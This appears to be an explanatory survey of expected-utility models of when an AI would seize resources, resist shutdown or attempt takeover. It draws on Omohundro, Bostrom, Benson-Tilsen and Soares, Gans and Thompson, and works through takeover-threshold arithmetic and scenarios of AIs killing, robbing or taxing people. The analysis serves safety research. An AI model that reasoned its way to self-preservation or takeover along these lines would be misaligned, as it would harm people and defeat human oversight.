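# Which incentives lead an expected-utility-maximising AI to catastrophic action

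## How expected-utility models represent an AI's choice

Expected utility theory is a mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, with roots in economics and philosophy. Researchers in AI safety, who study how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, use it to analyse what an advanced AI might do. They suppose that the AI chooses its actions by weighing their likely results, and ask when it would do better by its own standards to seize resources, resist shutdown or overthrow human control. They answer with small models, some only a few lines of algebra, and their answers differ largely because the models include different factors.

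A catastrophic action is one that permanently ends human control, or that kills or dispossesses people on a very large scale. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is concerned with agents that are much more intelligent than people and whose objectives give them reasons to seek power over humans. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, describes the worry as one about permanent disempowerment. An AI that delays its own shutdown by an hour, or steals one shipment of metal, has misbehaved without causing a catastrophe, because the effect is temporary or small. A successful takeover is a catastrophe even if nobody dies, because it ends human control over the AI and over the resources it wants.

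### Utility, probability and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes three components of expected-utility theory. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. A probability function gives every event a number between 0 and 1. A rule then ranks actions by expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The probabilities can be objective chances, as in a lottery, or the agent's own degrees of belief. An AI's choice about whether to attempt a takeover depends on its degrees of belief, so an overconfident AI might attempt one that had no real prospect of success.

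Suppose a chess program's utility depends only on how many games it wins. On its present computer it is certain to win 100 games. It could move to a faster machine and win 200 games with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.4 the move fails and it wins none. If utility equals games won, staying is worth 100 and moving is worth 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 0 = 120, so the program moves. Now suppose the odds and outcomes are the same, but utility is the square root of games won, so each further win adds less than the one before. Staying is then worth 10 and moving about 0.6 × 14.1 = 8.5, so the program stays. Economists call an agent with the square-root function risk-averse, and an AI that is risk-averse in resources may likewise prefer a sure, modest amount to a gamble on taking everything.

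In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Continuity means that if one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into both options leaves their ranking unchanged.

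The theorem does not restrict what the agent wants, so an AI devoted to paperclips and an AI devoted to human flourishing can both satisfy the axioms. The zero point and unit of the utility scale are also arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Assigning takeover a utility of 100 is therefore meaningful only relative to the utilities of the alternatives on the same scale.

Continuity matters for takeover in particular because it excludes outcomes of infinite value. If success were infinitely valuable to an AI, any nonzero chance of it would outweigh anything of finite value that humans could offer for peace. With finite utilities, the AI's choice can depend on its odds of success. Pascal's wager has the same structure as the infinite case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts such cases among the main challenges to expected utility theory.

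The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in a 2008 lecture that an advanced AI should satisfy the axioms because violating them leaves it open to exploitation (*AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro 2009). An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and energy without ending up any better off by its own standards. Omohundro concluded that a self-improving system would have an incentive to remove such flaws from itself if doing so took few resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was more cautious about the related case of incoherent probabilities. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) points out that an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmaker, or that simply refuses to bet, loses little by leaving them alone and saves the effort of fixing them. The models take expected-utility maximisation as a premise, and experiments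 are needed to find out whether real AI systems behave that way.

### Rewards that arrive over time

Shutdown matters to an AI because of what it would otherwise have gone on to do, so the models need a way to value a future. The usual device is a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which each later period's reward is multiplied. An AI that receives a reward r in every period, starting now, values the whole stream at

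V = r + γr + γ²r + γ³r + …

If an AI receives a reward r in every period and discounts each successive period by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, the total value of the stream is V = r + γr + γ²r + …. Everything after the first term is the original sum multiplied by γ, so V = r + γV, which gives V = r/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 the stream is worth 10r. With γ = 0.99 it is worth 100r, and more than a third of that value lies beyond the first hundred periods. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses this formula to model shutdown, with r as the reward for normal operation and zero reward after the AI is switched off.

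A patient AI, one with γ near 1, has much more to lose from shutdown than an impatient one. Patience does not always favour takeover, though, because it also raises the value of a long peaceful future. Its effect depends on where the AI's future rewards come from and what threatens them. Saklakov argues that a patient AI facing even a small recurring chance of shutdown has a strong incentive to remove the threat. The economist Henry Thompson reaches nearly the opposite result in one scenario of *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), where a superintelligence that lives off human output leaves people enough to stay productive, provided it is patient enough to care about what it can take later.

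### When takeover beats the peaceful alternative

The models share several terms, though few use all of them. The gain from resources is how much more of its goal an AI can achieve with extra energy, matter, computing power or money. The value of continued operation is what the AI would achieve if it kept running, often written r/(1−γ), where r is the reward per period and γ is the discount factor. The success probability q is the AI's own estimate of the chance that a takeover attempt works. A harm penalty lowers the AI's utility when its action harms people. For a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, this penalty is zero in most of the models. The peaceful alternative is the best option that involves no takeover, theft or resistance to shutdown. It might be trade, payment for work, or continuing to operate under supervision.

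Write S for the value of a successful takeover, which combines the resources gained with the value of operating free of human control. Write F for the value of a failed attempt, often zero because humans then shut the AI down. C is the takeover cost, i.e. whatever the AI loses by making the attempt, including any harm penalty, and A is the value of the peaceful alternative. The AI attempts takeover when

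qS + (1 − q)F − C > A.

In words: multiply the value of success by its probability, add the value of failure multiplied by its probability, subtract the costs, and compare the result with what peace would bring. As long as success is worth more than failure, the same condition reads

q > (A + C − F)/(S − F),

which gives the lowest confidence at which an attempt becomes worthwhile.

Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at S = 100, a failed one at F = 0 and the peaceful alternative at A = 40, and loses C = 5 by making the attempt. It attempts takeover if it thinks its chance of success is above 45%. If humans improve the peaceful alternative to 70, the threshold rises to 75%. If they instead treat the AI leniently after a failed attempt, so that F = 20, the threshold falls to about 31% because the AI has less to lose. Adding a harm penalty of 60 to the original case raises C to 65 and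 the threshold to 105%, so the AI stays peaceful even when it is certain that it would win.

Carl Shulman's *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (2010) makes this comparison central to the question of AI aggression. It argues that an AI that might defeat humanity, but cannot be confident of doing so, is less dangerous than the usual analysis of very powerful systems implies, since its lower chance of success also weakens its motive to fight. Shulman therefore proposes building systems whose demands for resources are easy to satisfy, and making credible commitments that narrow the gap between what an AI would gain from cooperation and from successful aggression.

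Some models drop terms to keep the algebra short. Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which sets q at 1 and removes F, and represents an aligned AI as one for which C is larger than any possible gain. C then combines lost resources with an aversion to harming people, but an AI can expect to lose resources without having that aversion. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015) imagines a chief executive who tells a company's AI to maximise profits. He expects the AI to refrain from theft and killing while legal penalties would reduce profits, but to commit those acts once it can calculate a way around the penalties. A harm penalty inside the AI's utility function would still count against those acts even if nobody found out.

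### Omohundro and Bostrom on survival and resources

The claim that very different goals lead to the same dangerous behaviour goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008. Omohundro used "drives" to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The standard example is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning games against good players.

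In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) works through the robot's reasoning. A future in which it is unplugged contains no more chess, and so has very low utility. Preventing that future becomes an instrumental goal, one it pursues because it helps with its other goals. If the robot believes that the roboticist will keep trying to unplug it, permanently stopping the roboticist becomes a goal too, and nothing in the utility function gives murder a negative weight. The robot would also play better with more computing power, and with money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

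Each step is a simple means-end inference. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduces each drive to a conditional: if the goal is to play good chess, and more resources help with that, then the robot should try to get more resources. There are exceptions for what Omohundro calls "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off. The conditional shows that resources are worth having, but not that robbery is the best way to get them. Omohundro lists trade alongside manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to obtain what others own. Choosing among these requires values for q, C, F and A, which the chess example does not give. The remedies in the same essay, cooperative goals and a legal system for machines, would affect those terms.

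Bostrom generalised the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that some instrumental goals would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals (things an agent wants for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people, for example, file a tax return without feeling any drive to do so. Gallow criticises the thesis in *Instrumental Divergence*, but does find that agents with randomly selected desires are biased towards certain kinds of choice, including preserving their desires and leaving less to chance. How many utility functions favour power is a separate mathematical question.

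Bostrom argues that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future has a reason to continue existing now, because its future self could often do something to advance that goal. Humans commonly value survival for its own sake as well. Designers could build an AI that places no final value on survival, but it would still care about survival as a means to its goal.

An AI that values its own survival for itself would resist replacement even by a perfect copy, whereas one that values survival only as a means would have no such reason to resist if it trusted the copy to carry on the work. Bostrom accordingly suggests that, for software, preserving goals may matter more than preserving any one running program. A model that gives the AI r per period while it runs, and nothing afterwards, fits either attitude. But if the AI values survival only as a means, using this model requires the extra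 assumption that nobody else will do the AI's work once it is gone. If a successor would do half of that work, the AI loses only half as much from shutdown.

Bostrom argues that even an AI with no rivals and no social status to maintain would have reason to seek more than a modest amount of resources, because mature technology could convert matter and energy into almost anything an agent might want, including faster computation, backup systems and defences. Acquiring more resources would also become much easier. Once an AI could build one self-reproducing space probe, a single launch could begin the colonisation of much of the observable universe. Discounting the future would not necessarily stop this expansion, because it reduces the present value of the resources a distant future probe would use by the same factor as the present value of those it would collect.

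Even a limited goal might not stop an AI from using more and more resources. An AI that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, since each test would add a little certainty, as long as testing didn't require it to give up anything it cared about. This is a substantial condition, and Bostrom notes that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to expand efficiently, or that compete with others of similar power.

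### What such a model can establish

Given S, F, C, A and q, the AI's choice follows by arithmetic, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption is wrong. The model is useful even when nobody knows the true values, because the algebra shows which option each change favours and sometimes that a single term, such as the harm penalty of 60, is enough to determine the choice.

The takeover comparison cannot show that a real system meets its assumptions. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* divides the requirements for rational takeover into three groups: the AI must be able to plan in pursuit of goals, its motivations must have the right structure, and its incentives must favour the attempt. The comparison addresses the incentives and assumes the other two requirements are met. The incentives are also hard to measure. Saklakov concedes that telling a slightly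 positive incentive from a slightly negative one would require very precise knowledge of the AI's expected utilities, accounting for uncertainty about its reward function.

Researchers have specified the terms of the expected-utility model in seven main ways. In the simplest, an AI can seize other people's resources without any loss to itself. Thompson lets a superintelligence choose between trading, taxing and stealing, and Saklakov adds the risk of shutdown. Other models describe a conflict in which either an AI or a government may strike first, or an AI choosing between a risky takeover and an offer of payment. Others examine objectives that leave out harm and penalties that add it back, and a set of theorems covers utility functions drawn at random. The eighth case is experimental. Researchers placed language models in simulated workplaces, with shutdown or cost-cutting at stake, and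 recorded what they did.

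## An AI that can seize other people's resources at no cost

An expected-utility model most easily produces a catastrophic choice when the success probability q is 1 and the takeover cost C is 0. The AI then attacks whenever it values success more than peace (S > A), and its only remaining motive is the wish for resources. Researchers have modelled this case both as an agent acting on a universe made up of regions and as a market in which one trader can kill the rest.

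### A universe made up of regions

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) wanted to support mathematically Omohundro's argument that most powerful AIs would try to acquire resources. Their model universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes one action in each. The resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there, and an action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. Resources include energy, matter, and technologies that make it possible to convert one resource into another.

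The agent's utility depends only on the final state and is a sum with one term for each region. The agent knows exactly what every action will do and picks the best plan available. It is indifferent to a region if that region's term stays the same whatever happens there. For example, an AI that cares only about the paperclips in its own factory is indifferent to the region where people live.

One might expect such an agent to ignore the people. But suppose it can act in their region in a way that returns everything it puts in, plus something extra. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call this a cheap lunch, or a free lunch if it needs no resources to begin with. They give the example of solar panels, which cost energy to make and repay it later. (Their formal definition is stricter than the example, since no single step may return less than the agent put in.)

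The agent could take nothing from the human region and do as well as it can elsewhere with the resources it has, or it could harvest the region and use the extra resources elsewhere. The human region adds the same constant to the agent's utility either way, so harvesting is better if the extra resources improve the outcome elsewhere at all. In that case, every optimal plan takes something from the region. If the extra resources make no difference elsewhere, the two plans are equally good, and an optimal agent might still harvest.

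The result also covers an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Let Δu be the largest difference that events there can make to its utility. If harvesting improves the outcome elsewhere by more than Δu, every optimal plan still takes some of the region's resources. For example, if Δu = 5, a gain of 8 elsewhere guarantees a harvest, but a gain of 3 does not.

These theorems show only that the agent takes something, and an agent that put up one solar panel in a desert would satisfy them. For a case of near-total stripping, Benson-Tilsen and Soares give a toy example, the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of m cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X, which stands for disorder. Burning a 0 or a 1 permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. Spending a unit changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The agent wants as many 1s as possible but gives no weight to those in the human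 region.

If at least m cells elsewhere start at 0, an optimal agent burns every cell in the human region, or all but one. An agent that left two unburned there could have done better. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could have burned one of the two and used the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains, it must have burned a cell elsewhere for energy, and it could have burned the two human cells instead and set that cell to 1.

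Giving the human region a positive weight does not protect it either. The agent still leaves at most one 0 there and turns the rest into 1s or burns them. People who wanted a particular pattern of 0s and 1s lose it in both cases, because the agent's utility depends on the state of their region but not on what they want.

### What would make the agent leave people alone

The proofs also show where the argument can fail. The agent has no reason to strip a region if doing so uses more resources than it yields, or if the agent has no use for what it would gain. It may also leave the region alone if it values the region's present state highly enough, and it will trade with the inhabitants if that brings in more than robbing them.

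Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI would take the Earth's resources as well as those of the asteroid belt, unless stripping the Earth used more resources than it yielded. They doubt that it would, since a square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries roughly 100 million joules of chemical energy in its plants and other living matter. Some critics have argued instead that the AI would leave humanity alone because the universe holds so much matter and energy. Others expect AIs to cooperate because trade benefits them, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept only while the AI is not much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

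Both replies depend on how much resistance an AI would meet, and the model provides little information about that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it can handle other agents only if the AI can predict the outcome of its actions around them. The AI is also outside the universe it acts on, so nobody can destroy it unless the modeller adds that possibility. The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that theorems about such specific environments give only limited support to Bostrom's thesis, which covers a wide range of situations. The Bit Universe shows that indifference is enough for disaster when an AI can take resources without giving anything up, but it doesn't show how often that would be possible in the real world.

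### A market in which one trader may kill the others

*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, expresses the same motive in a standard economic model. It responds to a complaint by the economist Tyler Cowen that people worried about extinction from AI had not produced a single model. It starts with a textbook exchange economy, in which each consumer owns some of every good, nobody produces anything, and everyone trades at market prices for the best bundle they can afford. At equilibrium prices, the total amount people want of each good equals the amount that exists.

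One consumer is a superintelligent AI that can kill all the others and take their goods before trading starts. Its budget is the market value of its own goods if it trades, but killing the others raises it to the value of all the goods.

By the theorem, there is always an equilibrium in which the AI kills everybody, and no other equilibrium gives it more utility. In the proof, the AI owns all the goods after the killing, and at some set of prices it chooses to consume exactly those goods. If it traded instead, it could not end up with more of any good than the whole supply, and having more of a good never makes it worse off.

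Under the post's assumptions, more of any good is always better. Every good therefore has a positive price, so killing people and taking their goods always enlarges the AI's budget. This rules out the tie that the post allows for when the AI already gets everything it wants by trading. The AI could be indifferent about sparing people only if it could reach a point where having more goods was no better.

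The author admits that adding a term for violent seizure "feels almost like cheating". The only reason agents in ordinary economic models don't murder each other for their goods is that the models give them no way to do it. The author still wants to record the result as a baseline, because many people who reject the conclusion are objecting to one of its assumptions and could be pressed to say which.

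The post contains no numbers, so this example uses invented ones to illustrate its model. There are two goods, A and B, with 10 units of each. The AI owns 1 unit of A and 9 of B, and humans own 9 of A and 1 of B. Each side's utility is √(ab), where a and b are the amounts of A and B it ends up with.

| What the AI does | A | B | Its utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps to itself | 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Trades 4 units of B for 4 of A | 5 | 5 | 5 |
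| Seizes everything | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Trade raises each side's utility from 3 to 5, so the AI gains from trading with people, but it gains more from seizing everything, which is worth 10. Seizure loses this advantage if the fighting destroys half of all the goods, because the AI would then be left with 5 of each, which it could have had by trading. It also loses the advantage if the chance of success q falls below one half and failure is worth 0, because 10q is then less than 5. Less destruction and a smaller risk of failure can together have the same effect. If the attack destroys a fifth of the goods, success is worth 8, and seizure is better than trade only if q is above 62.5%.

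The threshold is one half because the AI owns half of everything, measured at market prices. An AI that owned nine tenths of each good would have utility 9 in peace, so it would try to seize the rest only if its chance of winning were above 90%. An AI that owned one tenth would have utility 1 and would try at any chance above 10%.

### Could an AI do it, and would anyone build one that wanted to?

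The post's author calls it a very reasonable objection that an AI may be unable to kill everyone, and agrees that the model assumes this ability without explaining it. The author worries that an AI able to run many copies of itself could gain a huge technological lead. For a formal treatment, the post refers readers to Szentes (2024). *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* studies an economy where machines build new machines, and shows that if humans could understand and predict every AI perfectly, market prices would lead even badly misaligned machines to use resources efficiently. The post cites the paper for the more worrying case, in which misaligned AIs that favour copying themselves accumulate power.

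Killing everyone would be very hard. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people live in scattered places and varied circumstances, so anyone who argues that AI would cause extinction has to explain why nobody anywhere would survive and adapt. But the AI in the market model wants goods, and could take most of them while many people were still alive. The objection therefore weakens the claim that the AI would kill everyone more than the claim that it would dispossess people.

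Economists often expect AIs to keep one another in check, as people do. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* argues that AIs which each wanted humans dead would probably find a way to cooperate and divide what they seized, especially if a few companies made all the leading models. It adds that anyone who relies on AIs being too weak should support safeguards that keep them weak, such as limits on their power and deployment. This is a fair point about policy, but it leaves the size of q open. The paper's model also omits production, so the AI loses nothing by killing people who might have kept making things it wanted.

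Another objection is that developers will not pick a utility function at random, but will choose one that makes killing unattractive. The author agrees that this is the right aim and regards it as the central problem of AI alignment. The author argues that nobody has yet written down a utility function that is both safe and useful, and that nobody would know how to install one in an AI. As a compromise, the post proposes requiring companies to show that the goal they give an AI is safe to optimise. This would cost the companies little if safe goals are as easy to find as the optimists believe.

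### Goals that an AI can satisfy

An AI whose utility stops rising once it has enough resources is an exception to all of these results. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) proves a theorem about a "jungle" economy, in which the strong take whatever they like from the weak at no cost. If the AI is stronger than every human and would still gain from one more unit when it already had everything, then in the only equilibrium it takes everything. If it reaches its highest utility with less, some resources are left for people.

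A ceiling on utility helps only when the AI can get close to it peacefully. In the market example, an AI with a ceiling of 4 already reaches it through trade, so seizure adds nothing and the slightest loss or risk from attacking is enough to keep it peaceful. With a ceiling of 8, trade gives 5 and seizure gives 8, so the AI attacks if q is above 62.5%. For the same reason, a ceiling reduces the amount of resources an AI must be given to keep it from attacking.

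An apparent limit on the resources an AI can use may only reflect its present technology. Gans notes that paperclips need certain metals, so an AI that makes them has no immediate use for most of what people own. But it could research ways to make paperclips from other materials. In his model, it keeps investing in research until one more unit of investment would yield only one more unit of usable material, and by then it may have found a use for everything.

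An AI with a limited goal, such as Bostrom's 32 paperclips, can also keep checking whether it has met the goal because it is never certain. Gans extends the point to a target of one million. But if the AI's utility is its degree of belief that it has met the target, extra certainty adds little utility. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that it has succeeded, could become 99.9% sure by seizing the world's computers, and gets zero utility if the attempt fails. It should attack only if its chance of winning is above 99.1%. Endless checking is therefore a serious danger when seizure is free and certain to succeed, but a modest risk of failure removes most of that danger.

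Developers might instead build an AI that does not maximise. Herbert Simon suggested in 1956 that an agent could "satisfice", or carry out any plan whose expected utility passes a set threshold. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this would be safe, because building a powerful new agent to do the job is one sure way to pass the threshold. A satisficer could therefore choose a catastrophic plan even when a harmless one would be enough. *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* is more optimistic about goals that can be satisfied without violence, and presents competition as the main concern. AIs with limited goals would have less influence on the world than AIs with unlimited goals, and customers might prefer the unlimited ones.

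### An AI that cannot control its own helpers

In the jungle economy, the AI gets its strength without spending any resources. Gans then considers an AI that must spend resources to become stronger. People's strength ranges from 0 for the weakest to 1 for the strongest, and an AI that raises its own strength to y can rob everyone below y. If each additional victim owns more than the AI must spend to overpower them, the AI keeps going until it has robbed everyone.

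Suppose everyone owns the same amount, the total is 1, and an AI needs strength y to rob the weakest fraction y of people. If strength y costs 0.4y², robbing even the strongest person costs only 0.8 per unit of property, so the AI takes everything and gains 0.6 after costs. If strength y costs y², the cost of taking the next unit of property passes 1 when y reaches one half, so the AI robs only the weaker half of humanity and gains 0.25. A cost term can therefore limit a catastrophe without preventing it. Because the AI begins with no resources, it can start only if robbing its first victims costs nothing.

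So far the AI has been able to use resources to make itself stronger directly. Gans then supposes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. A paperclip AI that switched on such a specialist would face the same problem its human makers faced with the paperclip AI. The specialist would be stronger, would want the paperclip AI's resources, and would take them. The paperclip AI prefers some paperclips to none, so it never switches the specialist on. It does create research AIs, because it can withhold resources from them. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would get everything it has through voluntary trade and could not make people worse off.

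One objection is that the AI could order the specialist to hand over the resources it seizes. Gans replies that the specialist would always see some chance that it might be needed again or might need more power, so it would refuse to switch itself off and would keep using up resources meant for paperclips. He is less sure about an AI that can gain power by changing itself while keeping its original goal. If that is possible, the restraint disappears and the AI seizes everyone's resources as before. Gans leaves open whether it is possible and says that researchers should concentrate on this question.

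The argument also assumes that the AI is pessimistic. In Gans's proof, the specialist is certain to rob its maker. Digitopoly's *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?* (2017), a plain-language version of the argument, requires the AI to be 100% certain that it can control what it builds. An expected-utility maximiser doesn't need certainty. If a loyal specialist would raise the AI's utility from 5 to 10, and a disloyal one would leave it with 0, the AI creates the specialist whenever loyalty is more likely than not. If a loyal specialist would instead give the AI a million times as many paperclips as it has now, and each paperclip counted as much as the last, a chance of loyalty slightly better than one in a million would be enough.

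The legal scholar Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers both of Gans's assumptions too strong and defends a similar conclusion without them. He sees the main obstacle to self-improvement as goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI learns a goal that merely went along with the rewarded one during training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests with keys, in a setting where keys were scarce. When they later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest. An AI that trains a stronger successor, or retrains itself, can't be sure that the result will share its goals. Even exact copies may be rivals, for example if each copy's goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself.

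Salib expects an AI to hold back only if it recognises this danger before it can solve it. He thinks this is likely, since the risk is easier to see than to remove, and he predicts that AI progress will pause near human level if the choice is left to AIs. But he notes that humans might create a superintelligence without AI help. A fear of successors also does not restrain an AI that is already strong enough to rob people by itself, as the AI in the market model is.

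## A superintelligence that can trade, tax or steal

Thompson's model includes what people would go on to produce, unlike the market model in which an AI kills everyone and takes their goods. His superintelligence wants to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which humans own. It gives human welfare no weight. It is strong enough to control any helpers it creates, so unlike Gans's paperclip AI, it has no reason to fear disloyal specialists.

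Thompson considers four designs, which differ in what people or the AI can do, and asks how the AI gets its zinc in each. S is the AI's payoff from stealing everything people have at one moment, and E is its payoff from trade. S is larger than E in every design because the AI gives nothing in return for what it steals.

### Humans can punish theft

In the first design, the AI is strong enough to steal but not to escape punishment. It moves first and either buys the zinc at the market price or steals it. If it steals, humans either do nothing or take the zinc back and punish the AI. They might fine it, limit its electricity and computing power, cut off its internet access or keep a bond it had posted for good behaviour. The AI prefers unpunished theft to trade, and trade to punished theft.

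Thompson solves the game backwards, starting with the humans' decision. Humans lose something by punishing the AI, so they do it only if they would lose more by tolerating the theft. Suppose the AI gets 10 from unpunished theft, 6 from trade and −5 from punished theft. If humans would lose 8 by tolerating the theft and 5 by punishing it, they punish. The AI foresees this and trades, since 6 is better than −5, and trade is also the best outcome for humans. If humans would instead lose 12 by punishing the theft, they tolerate it, and the AI steals because it foresees this.

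Some theft may therefore go unpunished even in this design. Thompson compares this to societies tolerating some crime because preventing all of it would cost too much. But his game is played only once. An AI that could steal repeatedly might keep each theft just small enough not to be worth punishing.

The model also assumes that humans always catch an AI that steals. If the AI in the example expects to escape punishment with probability q, theft is worth 10q − 5(1 − q), which exceeds 6 when q is above about 73%.

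### Humans can move to a rival

Punishment stops working when the AI is stronger than any government. In the second design, several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and none can steal from another's territory. People cannot resist their local AI, but they can move part of their zinc production to a rival's. The AI also gains the option of skimming, Thompson's term for taking some of the zinc but leaving enough that people prefer to stay. The game now repeats indefinitely.

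If the AI steals everything, it gets S in that period and a smaller amount, s, in every later period, because people have moved some of their production to the rival. If it skims, it gets T in every period, and if it trades, it gets E. The payoffs rank S > T > s > E, so the AI never trades. People like trade best, then losing a little to skimming, then moving to the rival, and they like staying and losing everything least. Their fixed rule is to leave for good if the AI ever steals everything. The AI therefore skims if it is patient, to protect its future income, and steals everything once if it is impatient.

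The threat to leave works only if the rival would treat people better, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. If every AI stole everything, people would gain nothing by leaving. The AIs could also take away this option by colluding, much as *A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* predicts they would.

### One AI rules and nobody can leave

The third design has a single ruling AI and no exit. It is based on the economist Mancur Olson's theory of dictatorship. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) explains why people in 1920s China preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily to bandits who robbed them and moved on. When roving bandits compete to steal, people have little reason to produce anything. A "stationary bandit" who holds a territory and keeps other thieves out can collect more by taking only part of what people make, which leaves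 them a reason to produce more.

Olson calls this ruler's stake in the territory an "encompassing interest". The larger the ruler's share of any increase in income, the more he gains from making his subjects productive. If he receives a third of any increase, he will keep spending on public goods, such as a peaceful order, until the last dollar he spends raises the country's income by only three dollars. Olson compares him to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and contrasts him with a wolf that preys on elk.

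In Thompson's version, people have no moves at all. The AI can trade, steal everything or tax, and the ranking is again S > T > s > E, where T is now the tax it collects each period. After a theft it collects only s, because people who have lost everything have less reason to mine zinc. Taxing forever is worth T/(1−γ). Stealing everything at the start, and then taking whatever people produce in each later period, is worth S + γs/(1−γ). The AI taxes if

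T/(1−γ) ≥ S + γs/(1−γ).

Multiplying both sides by 1−γ gives T ≥ S − γ(S − s), which rearranges to

γ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

Suppose S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1. Theft then brings the AI 6 more than taxing now but 3 less in every later period, so it taxes if γ is at least 6/9, or about 0.67. At γ = 0.5, theft is worth 11 and taxation 8, so the AI steals. At γ = 0.9, theft is worth 19 and taxation 40, so it taxes. The same formula gives the condition for skimming in the second design, where s is low because people have left.

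Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. But a ruler's patience also depends on how secure he is. Olson points out that an autocrat who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, so subjects had good reason to wish their king a long life. Suppose an AI has γ = 0.9 but also a 30% chance in each period of losing its territory, and all income from it, to a rival. It should then discount future income by a factor of 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 per period, which is low enough for it to steal. In this design, an AI that cares only about the near future would take everything, even though developers might build it that way so that it won't plan a takeover years ahead.

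An AI might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate or capping its share. Thompson argues that this could benefit the AI, because people who felt secure would produce more. Olson doubted that anyone could fully trust such a promise from an autocrat, who can overrule any court that tries to enforce it. He found no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property. If people doubt the AI's promise and produce less, T falls. With S and s unchanged, a fall in T from 4 to 2 raises the required γ from 0.67 to 0.89.

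Tyler Cowen, the economist who asked for a model of extinction from AI, raised two other doubts about stationary bandits in a 2006 blog post, Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* Rulers such as Stalin and Mao may have wanted personal power more than revenue. A stationary bandit also has a lot to lose, so he may resist giving people more freedom for fear that a richer, freer society would overthrow him. The first doubt does not apply to an AI that wants only zinc, but the second applies if people might one day become strong enough to threaten it. The AI might then keep them poor even though this reduced its tax revenue.

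### The AI has a single chance to take

In the fourth design, the AI has no long-term stake in the people it deals with. Thompson imagines many superhuman AIs, each with only a weak claim to the same zinc, so each gets one chance to take it. Such an AI resembles a roving bandit and would probably steal everything.

But people now move first, choosing whether to mine a large amount of zinc to sell or only enough for their own use. The AI steals the zinc if they mine a large amount, but otherwise there is so little to steal that it could use its energy and computing power better elsewhere. Its payoffs rank S > E > I > s, where I is the payoff from ignoring people and s is the payoff from stealing from people who have produced very little.

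The AI can do better than I by paying in advance. People take the payment and mine the zinc, and the AI receives it later. Because of the delay, the trade is worth only γE to the AI when it pays. It therefore pays if γE ≥ I, or

γ ≥ I/E.

For example, if E = 6 and I = 3, the AI pays when γ is at least 0.5. People keep their side of the bargain because the AI would otherwise return and take what little they had. If the AI is too impatient to wait for the zinc, it ignores them, and they keep producing only enough for themselves. Thompson adapts this argument from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in late precolonial west central Africa.

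People would not need to organise a strike for this to work, since nobody gains by mining zinc that an AI will steal. But it works only if the AI cannot force them to mine and does not take its payment back when it collects the zinc. Thompson's game does not include either move, though both seem possible for an AI that can take whatever it likes.

Thompson describes people's position as getting worse with each design, but the payoffs do not quite support this. The ruling AI in the third design taxes people and gives nothing in return, whereas in the fourth design a patient AI pays for its zinc and people receive their best payoff.

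### What it takes to reach the worst outcome

Thompson concludes that the AI will take everything, the worst outcome, only if three conditions hold at once: humans cannot impose credible sanctions, they cannot leave, and the AI is impatient.

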